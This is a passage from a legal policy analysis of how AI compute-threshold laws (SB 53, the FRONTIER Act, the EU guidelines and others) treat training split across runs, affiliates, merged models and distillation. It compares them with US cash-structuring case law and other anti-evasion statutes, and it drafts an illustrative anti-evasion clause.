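The guidelines refer to the "original model" without specifying which model that is when several companies modify a model in turn. If each of nine companies adds 30 percent to the compute of the model it receives, the last model has more than ten times the compute of the first, but no company has added a third to the model it received. If each addition is instead compared with the first model, the second company already exceeds the one-third threshold, because its addition is 39 percent of the first model's compute.

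The Commission treats a third of the original compute as an indicative criterion, not a safe limit. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Much smaller modifications may do so. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that some institutions have quickly and materially changed an open model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on modest data, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the fraction at present and calls the test forward-looking.

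### Three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hypothetical model from earlier, with 500 billion weights and three training runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, shows how far the rules diverge. Each run starts from the weights the last one produced, and the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All the results below use a threshold of 10²⁶. The EU's actual threshold is 10²⁵, which the first run would cross a quarter of the way through, so this split would not avoid it. The comparison therefore assumes that the EU has raised its threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommended. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

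If one developer carries out all three runs, the runs count together under every rule, and the total passes 10²⁶ halfway through the third. Under SB 53, the developer's duties could begin with the first run if it already intended to do the other two. The FRONTIER text doesn't mention intended computing but covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so it is less clear whether the developer would have duties during the first two runs.

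Now suppose three affiliates each do one run. SB 53's count includes the original run and the modifications "the developer" applies. On a narrow reading, the third affiliate's total includes its own modification and the first affiliate's original run, but not the second affiliate's modification, which makes 8 × 10²⁵. On a generous reading, it includes all three. Either way, the third affiliate itself used only 4 × 10²⁵, so it isn't a frontier developer, and neither are the others. California's attorney general could argue that the parent company is the person who used the computing power, since it planned and paid for all three runs. That argument seems decent if the affiliates are shells but weak if each has its own staff and budget.

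The FRONTIER text covers an entity that has trained a frontier model using a quantity of computing above the threshold, and it doesn't separately require that the developer used the computing itself. On the generous reading the third affiliate has done that, and on the narrow reading nobody has. Under the EU guidelines, the three runs count as one if the affiliates were working on behalf of whichever of them markets the model. If they weren't, the second affiliate doubled the compute of the model it received and the third increased it by half, so both are providers in their own right. The Commission's annex also counts the training behind any weights a model started from, which puts the third affiliate's model at 1.2 × 10²⁶.

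If three unrelated companies train a model in turn by building on published weights, SB 53 covers none of them. The FRONTIER text is as unclear as before. The EU guidelines cover the third company, even though it did only a third of the training and may have had no contact with the other two.

| Counting rule | One developer | Three affiliates | Three unrelated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over | Probably nobody over | Nobody over |
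| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU guidelines, if the threshold were 10²⁶ | Over | Over | Third company over |
| Illustration: SB 53 with affiliates' compute pooled | Over | Over | Nobody over |
| Illustration: every run in the lineage counts | Over | Third affiliate over | Third company over |

The EU guidelines and the full lineage count give the same result for unrelated companies only because the third run is so large. If the third company had added 2.5 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, still over the threshold. But that would be only about 31 percent of the compute already in the model, so the company would normally not be a provider under the EU guidelines.

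### What passes from one run to the next

In the three-run example, each company takes over a complete set of weights. Developers also pass on less than a complete set, which makes it harder to say whether the runs should count as a single run.

A developer may test a new training method, learn that it works, delete the experimental model and start again with only that knowledge. The Commission does not count computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues would also ignore discarded branches, because they see such experiments as advancing the field rather than one model. A developer who splits training to evade a threshold may be tempted to call the first run a failed experiment and then continue from its checkpoint. Under the Commission's rule that run would still count, because it trained weights that the later model started from. An inspector would need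 the files to check where the later model's weights came from.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one. A developer might train a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, train two copies of it further on different data with 3 × 10²⁵ each, and average the two sets of weights. Each copy has 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training behind it, which is below the threshold. The merged model has 1.2 × 10²⁶, counting the shared base once, as Erben and colleagues recommend. The Commission's guidelines also count the training behind all the merged weights. But SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and averaging takes almost no computing, so a developer could argue that it modified one copy slightly and that the work on the other belongs to a different model.

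Two merged models are not twice as capable as one, and Erben and colleagues worry that counting the compute of both in full would discourage merging, which some developers already use routinely. They recommend a more lenient rule when a developer builds several trained models into a "mixture of experts", a model made of subnetworks of which only a few process each token. They would count only the largest model's compute, so a mixture of ten 10²⁵ FLOP models would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think such a mixture draws on existing abilities rather than creating new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they saw no evidence that anyone would do so on a large scale.

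The Commission's guidelines instead count the training compute behind all the combined weights, which makes the mixture a 10²⁶ FLOP model. For a law concerned with splitting, the Commission's rule is better. It will sometimes overstate what a model can do, but a provider can present evidence that its model isn't among the most advanced. Under the lenient rule, the regulator might never learn of the model.

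In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" without copying its weights. For example, a teacher with a trillion weights might generate 5 trillion tokens of text to train a student with 100 billion weights. Training the student takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Generating the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate the text, even for samples the developer discarded. The student therefore counts as 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

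If the text is publicly accessible, the Commission also excludes the compute used to generate it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The same student then counts as 3 × 10²⁴. A developer could take advantage of this by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then use that data too. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data whether or not it is public, because other developers could reuse it in other models. They concede that the AI Act's recital supports counting it. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, went further than any of these. Before it was amended, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

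Distillation is a limited way to evade a compute threshold because someone has to train the teacher model, and if that model is over the threshold, its developer has duties of its own.

### Developers who never cooperated

The full lineage count is the hardest rule to evade, but it also covers the most people who had nothing to do with each other. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a university team fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, so under this rule the team has produced a frontier model, though it contributed only 2 percent of the compute. If the published model is already over the threshold, anyone who customises it over a weekend on a rented server has also produced a frontier model. None of these people arranged anything with the original developer, who may not know they exist.

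Merging produces similar results with even less effort. A hobbyist who averages two unrelated public models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each gets a model that counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU. The one-third test should protect the hobbyist, since averaging takes hardly any compute, but the guidelines discuss merging only in terms of how to measure compute and don't explain how the two rules interact.

A downstream company also may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since developers often don't disclose it. If the company can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP where the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ where it doesn't. For a company building on a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit then falls from about 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a factor of about eighty, because the original developer didn't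 disclose its compute. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, crossing the limit brings fairly light duties, mostly documenting the modification. The lower limit would be harder to justify if crossing it brought a licensing requirement or a ban.

Any exemption for unrelated developers also protects collaborators who appear unrelated. Three companies could agree privately that each will train a model for a while, publish the weights and leave the next stage to another. On paper, they would look like three companies that had downloaded one another's work without any agreement. Pooling affiliates' compute wouldn't catch them, because they have different owners. Counting the compute from a model's full lineage would, but it would also catch developers who had no such agreement. The Commission's rule on work done "on behalf of" a provider covers some of these agreements, but it fits a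 contractor better than a partner who trains one stage for its own benefit.

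## Drafting the prohibited act for AI training

If a legislature copied the cash structuring offense into an AI law and changed "transaction" to "training run", the new offense would mostly punish developers who had already broken the law. Structuring had to be a separate crime because banks add up cash only within one business day, and no other law clearly covered customers who spread deposits over several days. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules have no such gap, because they keep adding to a model's compute total for as long as its developer trains it.

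A developer that trains the hypothetical model from earlier in three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and must publish whatever documents the law requires. If it publishes nothing, it has violated the law, and nobody has to prove why it split the training.

The duty also falls on the developer itself, not on an intermediary like a bank. Travelers who carry cash across the border are in the same position, and the U.S. Code makes it a crime for them to "fail to file" their own report, or to structure the shipment, to evade the requirement. A similar ban for AI developers would raise the penalty for some violations, but it wouldn't bring anyone new under the law.

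A direct copy of the bank structuring offense would also punish conduct that legislators should welcome. A bank customer commits structuring if she takes back some cash at the counter to avoid a report. The AI equivalent is a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but trains a smaller model with 9 × 10²⁵ to stay below the threshold. The customer can still deposit the rest of her cash next week, whereas operations that a developer never runs don't make any model more capable. By setting a threshold, the legislature has decided that developers of smaller models needn't bear these duties, so a developer that builds one has complied. An AI offense should therefore apply only when the divided training adds up to more than the threshold.

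### What a separate crime would still reach

The largest gap in the current rules is training split between companies. SB 53 probably misses a model that three affiliates, or three unrelated companies, train in turn, while counting all the compute in a model's lineage would also catch people who never cooperated. An offense based on purpose can separate the two groups. It would cover three companies that agreed to train a third of a model each so that none would cross the threshold, but not three that downloaded and built on one another's work without such an agreement, even if the resulting models were identical.

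How much this adds depends on how the law defines a developer. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues that lapsed with that Congress, covered models trained with a "total quantity" of more than 10²⁶ operations, no matter who had performed them. It defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" such a model, including by taking steps to start a training run. The third affiliate in the example would plainly be a developer under that definition, and so would a university team that fine-tuned a published frontier model over a weekend. If a legislature were willing to accept that result, an anti-structuring offense would add less.

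An offense could also cover a developer who keeps a cloud provider from reporting, but only if the provider has a duty to report. Romney's bill would have required cloud companies to apply know-your-customer standards to foreign customers, which meant collecting their names, locations and beneficial ownership details and reporting any who might threaten national security. Because these requirements covered only foreign customers, an American developer who split a training run among five providers would not have caused any of them to miss a report. A foreign developer might have escaped notice by renting from each provider through a different American shell company.

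The offense should cover people who help split a training run only if they know the purpose is to evade the threshold. A contractor that trains one stage, or a broker that rents cloud accounts in other people's names, has no duties of its own under SB 53. In cash structuring cases, the helper is often a friend carrying an envelope of cash, who can be expected to wonder why. The helpers in a training run would include ordinary employees. An engineer whose manager tells her to stop at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and send the checkpoint to a partner may find the instruction odd, but companies hand over checkpoints for many reasons.

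Finally, a crime could cover attempts that the authorities discover before the total crosses the threshold. SB 53 partly does this already, since it covers a single developer from the first run if the developer intends to exceed the threshold, but it doesn't cover three affiliates that plan to exceed it together. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, and during that delay a developer that has secretly crossed the threshold can't be in breach of the duty to publish. Congress included attempts in the crime of structuring cash transactions because of a similar delay.

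To convict someone of an attempt, US courts generally require intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. A presentation about how to divide a run would probably not be a substantial step, but finishing the first run and sending its checkpoint to an affiliate that has booked chips for the second probably would be.

### When the threshold triggers a report

The case for making evasion a crime depends on what the developer is evading. Most current laws require developers to produce documents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that closely follows California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. The federal draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day.

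If such a law also made splitting a five-year felony, a developer that openly refused to publish its safety framework would pay a fine, while the managers of one that split its training to avoid needing a framework could go to prison. Banking law avoids this inconsistency because a bank's own willful failure to report is also a crime, one for which the Bank of New England was convicted.

If failing to report is only a civil violation, a criminal offense should probably be limited to concealment, such as renting chips under false names or lying about where a checkpoint came from. A company that tells the regulator its affiliate trained the second stage has hidden very little. If the regulator disagrees with the company's reading of the law, it can take the company to court.

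### When the threshold triggers a license

A developer who evades a licensing requirement takes away the government's chance to stop a dangerous model. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a 2024 model law from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that included permits and hardware monitoring. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Senator Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also lead to licensing, after an initial pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that under the bill, firms would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment.

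Romney's bill had no anti-evasion clause, and it shows how approval rules can fail without one. Anyone who wanted to deploy a covered model had to notify a new office in the Commerce Department, which could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison. But the U.S. Senate text allowed the office to prohibit a model only after a review, and an initial review began with the developer's notice. A developer who split up its training and never gave notice would therefore have no prohibited model to deploy. If discovered, it risked a fine of up to $1 million a day, while a developer who gave notice and then defied a prohibition risked prison.

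In a licensing system, then, lawmakers have good reason to punish evasion at least as severely as defiance. An offense that covers the splitting itself would also let the authorities act before the model is released, which matters if the model could do damage inside the developer's own network or be stolen.

### When the threshold marks a ban

Evasion is most serious under a ban, because a developer who splits training is trying to build what the law forbids. A ban can make splitting harder, though not impossible, by adding a lower reporting threshold, as the treaty from Scher and colleagues does at 10²² FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the treaty's limit. Three equal runs would each stay below the limit, but the developer would have to report each one. To stay below the reporting threshold as well, the developer would need more than 200 runs.

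The Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause based on compute with a permanent ban based on ability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and end once a new federal department had set its rules. A developer could try to avoid the pause by splitting a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations into three runs below the threshold. The permanent ban covers superintelligence regardless of the compute used to train it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A developer who stopped one short training stage before finishing such a system might therefore already have broken the ban.

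Defining the prohibited act by what a system can do makes splitting compute pointless, but the definition can cover much more than a sponsor intends. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. If Reason is right, the leading developers would violate the ban just by keeping their current models, almost regardless of how they had split the training.

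### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no law or bill.

> (1) No person shall, for the purpose of keeping a compute requirement from applying or from being noticed,
>
> (a) divide the training of one model among separate runs, persons or computing accounts, if the total training exceeds the threshold for that requirement;
>
> (b) cause a computing provider to omit a required report, or to file a false or incomplete one; or
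>
> (c) attempt either act, or knowingly help another person commit it.
>
> (2) Training belongs to one model if its results enter that model's weights through a checkpoint, merged weights or exchanged updates.
>
> (3) A compute requirement is a reporting duty, license requirement or ban that a compute threshold triggers, whoever must comply with it.

Unlike SB 53's definition of a developer, the words **"no person"** clearly cover a parent company that did no computing but told three subsidiaries to do a run each. In the cloud case, they also cover someone who rents the accounts on the developer's behalf. They make no difference when one developer trains in successive runs, because that developer already has the duty.

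The clause needs both "from applying" and "from being noticed" because dividing a model among companies may keep the duty from applying, while dividing one company's run among cloud accounts only hides the run. For successive runs by a single developer, only "noticed" fits well, because a cumulative count applies whether or not the developer divides the training. A developer who mistakenly believes that a new name restarts the count still has the forbidden purpose, much as the Davenports did even though one of their banks filed a report.

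If the law requires only a report, a legislature could delete "from applying". The offense would then cover hidden splits but not open ones, where a company argues that the law doesn't apply to its divided project. If the law requires a license or imposes a ban, keeping the phrase is easier to defend, because even an open split may produce a model that the government had no chance to review.

Paragraph (2) defines **"divide the training of one model"** by what passes between the runs. A developer who resumes from a checkpoint has continued training the same model. If two companies each train a copy and average the weights, the merged model includes the training done by both. Machines that exchange updates are training one model, even if they are rented through five accounts and no single provider can see the connection. Two runs with nothing in common are separate, regardless of who owns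 them.

Distillation falls outside the definition because the student model doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. A legislature could add it, but would then have to decide whether a company that trains on text from another company's chatbot has joined the other company's training effort. Leaving distillation out seems better for a criminal law. A civil rule for counting compute can deal with synthetic data, as the EU's does.

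The words **"in total exceeds the threshold"** protect a developer who settles for a smaller model. They also require prosecutors to calculate the compute, and the usual methods of estimating it differ by a factor of about 1.4. If a model's estimated total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, a defendant can plausibly say that the real figure was below 10²⁶, so prosecutors would do well to choose cases far over the threshold. Under this wording, the offense is not complete until the total passes the threshold, so a scheme discovered after two of three runs would be an attempt.

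**"Cause a computing provider to omit a required report"** covers a customer who rents everything from one provider but disguises the job so that the provider doesn't recognise it as reportable training. It does not cover a customer who splits training among providers to keep each one's share below its reporting threshold, because no report is then required. Paragraph (a) covers that customer, since a "compute requirement" includes duties that fall on someone other than the customer. The cash statute bans the two kinds of evasion separately, also because no report is required below the threshold.

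**"Knowingly help"** covers an affiliate that trains the second stage because its parent wants to avoid a license, and a cloud reseller that supplies false names for that purpose. It does not cover an engineer who follows an odd instruction without knowing the reason for it. A lawyer who explains how a threshold works should be as safe as a bank teller who explains the $10,000 rule, but a lawyer who draws up sham contracts between the companies should be covered.

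Only the words "for the purpose of" in the clause distinguish companies that plan a split together from companies that happen to build on one another's models. If prosecutors could prove that purpose just by showing that the runs together exceeded the threshold, the clause would amount to a full lineage count enforced with prison sentences.

### What counts as one offense

Prosecutors could count each training run, or each rented chip, as a separate crime. Posner's approach to the Davenports' deposits suggests one offense for each model whose training a defendant splits to evade a requirement, regardless of the number of runs.

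However, a developer might split the training of a base model and then make five products from it with a little fine-tuning. All five would have compute totals above the threshold, even though the developer had only one plan to evade it. The law could treat later versions as part of the same offense unless the defendant splits their further training for a forbidden purpose.

Fines need a different rule because several AI proposals charge by the day. A daily fine works when a company has missed a deadline, but if an arrangement between companies kept the duty from arising, there is no deadline to count from. The law could instead count from the day the combined training passed the threshold until the participants disclosed the split. In the three-run example, if the authorities found the arrangement 200 days after the threshold was passed, a fine of $1 million a day would come to $200 million.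 That is more than the cost of the computing, which is about $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP by the earlier estimate.

The $1 million daily penalty was a maximum in Romney's bill. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, makes it a minimum, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A minimum prevents a regulator from settling with a large company for a trivial sum, but it works badly when the measurement is uncertain. A small firm that misjudged its compute by 10 percent and came forward after 30 days would owe at least $30 million. A maximum, or a percentage of the training cost, would allow for honest mistakes.

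Criminal penalties could depend on which requirement the developer evaded. Splitting to avoid a report might carry a fine, with prison only for false statements, while splitting to avoid a license or a ban might carry several years in prison. Drafters should not copy the cash statute's aggravated penalty, which doubles the maximum sentence when a person structures "while violating another law of the United States". A developer who splits its training and doesn't report it usually also violates the AI law, so if that law were federal, many ordinary cases would count as aggravated.

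A fine also leaves the developer with the model, and if the model is valuable enough, the company may treat the fine as part of the cost of training. The Sanders–Casar bill would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For a model that merely lacked a license, a court could order the company to stop using the weights until the regulator had reviewed them. That seems fairer than destroying a model that might be harmless, and it would remove most of the gain from skipping the review.

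### Anti-evasion wording in other laws

US export controls have a broader ban than the cash statute. 15 CFR 764.2 bans any action intended to evade the export rules or an order or license under them. It separately forbids causing or aiding a violation, attempting one, and concealing facts from the authorities. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

A drafter who borrowed this wording would not have to predict every way to divide a training run, which is a real advantage because new methods appear often. But readers learn little from "any action" about which acts are criminal. A customer of an AI company might wonder whether shortening a run counts. A list of forbidden acts better meets the fair-warning objection that freed Anzalone. The illustrative clause therefore names dividing training and misleading a provider, though it may miss other acts.

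Merger law instead disregards steps taken to avoid a duty. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before closing. If they split the deal into smaller steps to avoid notifying, 16 CFR 801.90 requires the agencies to apply the rules to the substance of the transaction. The companies are then treated as having had a duty to notify from the start, and they owe a civil penalty for each day they were in violation. Purpose matters here too, but it determines whether the companies had to notify rather than whether someone goes to prison.

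The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties for evasion. According to the sponsors' summary, it would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. A person could receive up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

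| Wording | What it does | Is purpose required? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash structuring | Forbids listed acts | Yes | 5 years in prison, or 10 if aggravated |
| Export controls | Forbids any action to evade | Yes | 20 years in prison |
| Merger notification | Disregards the device and applies the duty | Yes | Daily civil penalty |
| Sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Punishes attempts to "circumvent" | Not stated | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
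| Romney's 2024 bill | No anti-evasion clause | – | Fine of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance |

"Circumvent" usually implies intent, but the summary doesn't define the word. Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. If recklessness were also enough for circumvention, a company could commit the crime by continuing to train a downloaded model without checking how much compute had gone into it. Failing to check may be careless, especially during a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it isn't structuring. An offense with a 20-year sentence should distinguish more clearly between a company that plans a split and one that fails to investigate its supplier.

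### A civil rule that ignores the split

An AI law could borrow the merger rule without making splitting a crime. It might require the regulator to treat people who divide a model's training to avoid a compute requirement as one developer. With the three affiliates, the regulator would add up the runs, reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and demand the documents that a single company would have had to provide. In a corporate group, the parent is the obvious choice to provide them. If three independent companies agreed to split the training, the law could hold all of them responsible until one complied.

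A civil rule has several advantages over a criminal offense. The government wants the safety documents, or the chance to review the model, more than it wants a conviction. In a civil case, it normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer that relied on a mistaken reading of the law can file late and carry on. Legitimate partners are also less likely to avoid sharing checkpoints for fear that a prosecutor will later misread their emails.

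The weakness of the civil rule is that it works only on splits that the regulator finds. Suppose evading a license is worth $50 million to a developer, mainly because it can release its model months earlier, and there is a one in five chance of being caught in time to lose that gain. If the regulator then merely requires a license, the developer expects to gain 0.8 × $50 million, or $40 million, by trying. To remove the incentive, a fine F must satisfy

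0.2 × F > 0.8 × $50 million

which makes F more than $200 million. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the fine must exceed $450 million. A successful AI company may be able to pay that, but a shell company set up to train one stage can't. Its owners could let it go bankrupt and keep the checkpoint.

A criminal penalty helps because it can fall on the individuals who planned the scheme, and they can't shift a prison sentence onto a shell company. Prison may also deter an executive more than a fine that shareholders will mostly pay. But a long maximum sentence doesn't make anyone more likely to be caught, and people planning to split a training run in secret presumably expect to get away with it.

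The civil rule seems the better main remedy for today's reporting laws, with ordinary penalties for false statements when a company lies. Where the law requires a license or imposes a ban, a legislature has good reason to add a crime for people who conceal a split and keep the civil rule for the companies involved. The regulator could then order a review of a suspicious model without first deciding whether anyone should go to prison.

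## Proving the purpose of evasion

Bank records usually show what the defendant in a structuring case did, but not why. US courts have therefore had to decide how much a defendant must know about the law and how much a jury may infer from the deposits alone. A crime of splitting AI training would also depend on purpose. A training effort involves far fewer transactions from which to infer that purpose, but it usually produces much more documentation.

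### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back on the due date with $100,000 in cash. An official explained that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to escort him to nearby banks.

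The banks told him that they too had to report large cash transactions. He bought checks for $9,500 each, from a different bank each time, and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one check each and canceled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the banks' reports. The government did not claim that the cash came from crime. The two sides disputed whether the government also had to prove he knew that splitting it was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that this proof wasn't required, the jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it by a 5–4 vote in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

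Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion depended on the word "willfully". At the time, the ban on structuring had no penalty of its own. A separate section punished anyone "willfully violating" any of the cash-reporting rules. If a purpose of evading the report were enough for guilt, Ginsburg reasoned, "willfully" would add nothing, since the ban already required that purpose. Lower courts applying the penalty clause to related reporting duties had also read "willfully" to require a purpose to disobey the law, and she thought the word should have the same meaning whichever rule was violated.

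Ginsburg rejected the government's argument that nobody has an innocent reason to split cash to evade a report. She gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. People also split payments lawfully to avoid other rules. Under the gift tax rules of the time, a taxpayer could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without reporting either gift.

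Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He also distinguished structuring from the neighboring offenses. A bank that knows it must file a report also knows that failing to file is illegal. A customer has no report to file, so he can know about the bank's duty without realizing that his own conduct is a crime. Blackmun accepted that tax crimes require knowledge of the law, but he attributed that to the complexity of tax law, whereas the structuring rules were "perhaps among the simplest in the United States Code". He predicted that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct.

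In the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. According to the Department of Justice, investigators had generally not collected evidence about whether suspects knew that structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. The decision also applied retroactively, and people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions. In 1988 the Treasury had proposed that banks notify customers of the ban, which might have made evidence of suspects' knowledge easier to find, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

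Congress responded within nine months. The structuring section has had its own penalty clause since September 23, 1994. In the U.S. Code, that clause punishes whoever "violates this section" and does not include the word "willfully".

### What prosecutors must prove now

In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, listed what prosecutors have had to prove since the amendment. The defendant must have structured transactions, known that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. Prosecutors don't have to prove he knew that structuring was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would now probably be guilty, because the government conceded in the Supreme Court that its reading of the law, which Congress then adopted, covered her. Blackmun was less sure, because he thought a person with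 a real business reason for frequent deposits wasn't evading anything.

An AI law would have to choose between the rule in *Ratzlaf* and the rule that replaced it. Under Blackmun's distinction, the choice affects developers that have no duty of their own. A single company that hides a run above the threshold has such a duty, and if it knows about the duty, it knows that it is breaking the law. Three affiliates that each stay below the threshold may have no duty. Like the bank customer, they could know the threshold well and still not know that dividing a model to avoid it is a crime. A separate offense would mainly be aimed at developers like these.

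The rules for counting training compute are closer in complexity to tax law than to the $10,000 rule. Lawyers disagree about how to count merged models, successive modifications and affiliates, so a company could plausibly make an honest mistake. But a company that can pay for 10²⁶ FLOP of training can also pay for legal advice, so proof that it knew the law should be easier to find than it was for gamblers and shopkeepers in 1994. Managers might avoid legal advice to stay ignorant of the law. Even so, requiring proof that defendants knew the law before sending them to prison seems reasonable, at least until the counting rules settle.

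### Inferring purpose from deposits

William MacPherson was a New York City police officer who also rented out property. In December 1997, someone injured at one of his buildings sued him for $2.5 million, and he had no insurance. By the end of August 1999 he had withdrawn $220,000 in cash from Citibank, apparently to put it out of the claimant's reach. He took it in four withdrawals, each large enough for the bank to report. He settled the suit for $27,000 in September 2000 and started depositing cash the same month.

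He deposited $9,000 on September 26, $8,000 on September 27 and $3,000 on September 28. On six days between October 2 and November 13, he deposited $9,000 at each of three different banks. By January 16, 2001, he had made 32 deposits totaling $258,100, none of them above $10,000.

Prosecutors had no direct evidence that MacPherson knew about the reporting rule. The jury convicted him, the trial judge threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, and the Second Circuit restored it. Judge Raggi reasoned that MacPherson had held the money for years, so he didn't need to deposit it in pieces, and that he had gone to a lot of inconvenience to keep every deposit below $10,000. She held that a jury could infer from that pattern alone that he knew about the rule and intended to evade it.

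MacPherson's earlier withdrawals strengthened the case against him. A Citibank manager testified that she normally filled in the report with the customer present, and he had apparently gone through this procedure at three branches on one day in 1999. He argued that he no longer had any reason to hide the money once the suit was over. Raggi replied that motive is not an element of the crime, though a jury may consider its absence.

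The same court reached the opposite result for Dewey Taylor, who owned a liquor store in Buffalo. On each of seven days in 2008 and 2009, he made two or three cash deposits totaling more than $10,000. On May 9, 2008, for example, he put $9,100 into the store's account and $2,000 into his own. Taylor conceded that a jury could find he knew the reporting rule. The Second Circuit nevertheless held in *United States v. Taylor* (2016) that no rational jury could find he intended to evade it.

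Taylor had handed each set of deposits to a single teller, nearly always within minutes of each other, and the credit union's policy was to add such deposits together. In the same period he had made 17 single deposits above $10,000. One of them, for $14,500, came three days after a pair of supposedly structured deposits. Two others were for $10,100, an unlikely choice for someone avoiding a $10,000 threshold. The store also took in cash constantly, so he had no single sum to split.

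The jury had also convicted Taylor of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and the Second Circuit upheld that conviction. At oral argument, the government suggested that the large deposits came from the store and the split ones from drugs. That might have explained the odd pattern, but prosecutors had never presented this theory to the jury.

Proof can also fail because the defendant may not have understood which rule he was avoiding. In *United States v. Baydoun*, a 1993 case that the Second Circuit discusses, a man brought $16,700 to a bank, and the teller told him that a deposit over $10,000 required a "form". He deposited $3,000 and then the rest in small amounts over the next two days. Another appeals court found no evidence that he meant to keep anything from the government, since the teller had not told him that the form was a government report. Raggi declined to decide whether she would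 follow that reasoning on the same facts.

### Australia's reasonable conclusion

Australia makes the purpose of evasion easier to prove, but requires it to be a more important motive. Section 142 of its Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 applies to anyone who is a party to two or more transactions that are too small to report, or who causes someone else to be. Under the text in force on June 4, 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), the person commits an offense if "it would be reasonable to conclude" that avoiding a reportable transaction was the "sole or dominant purpose" of the arrangement. The court must consider the value of each transaction, the total, the period they covered, the intervals between them, where they took place and any explanation the person has given. The maximum prison sentence is five years, as in the United States.

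A defendant can still win by proving that avoiding the report was not the sole or dominant purpose. According to the Federal Register of Legislation, the defendant bears the legal burden on this point, which in Australian criminal law means showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

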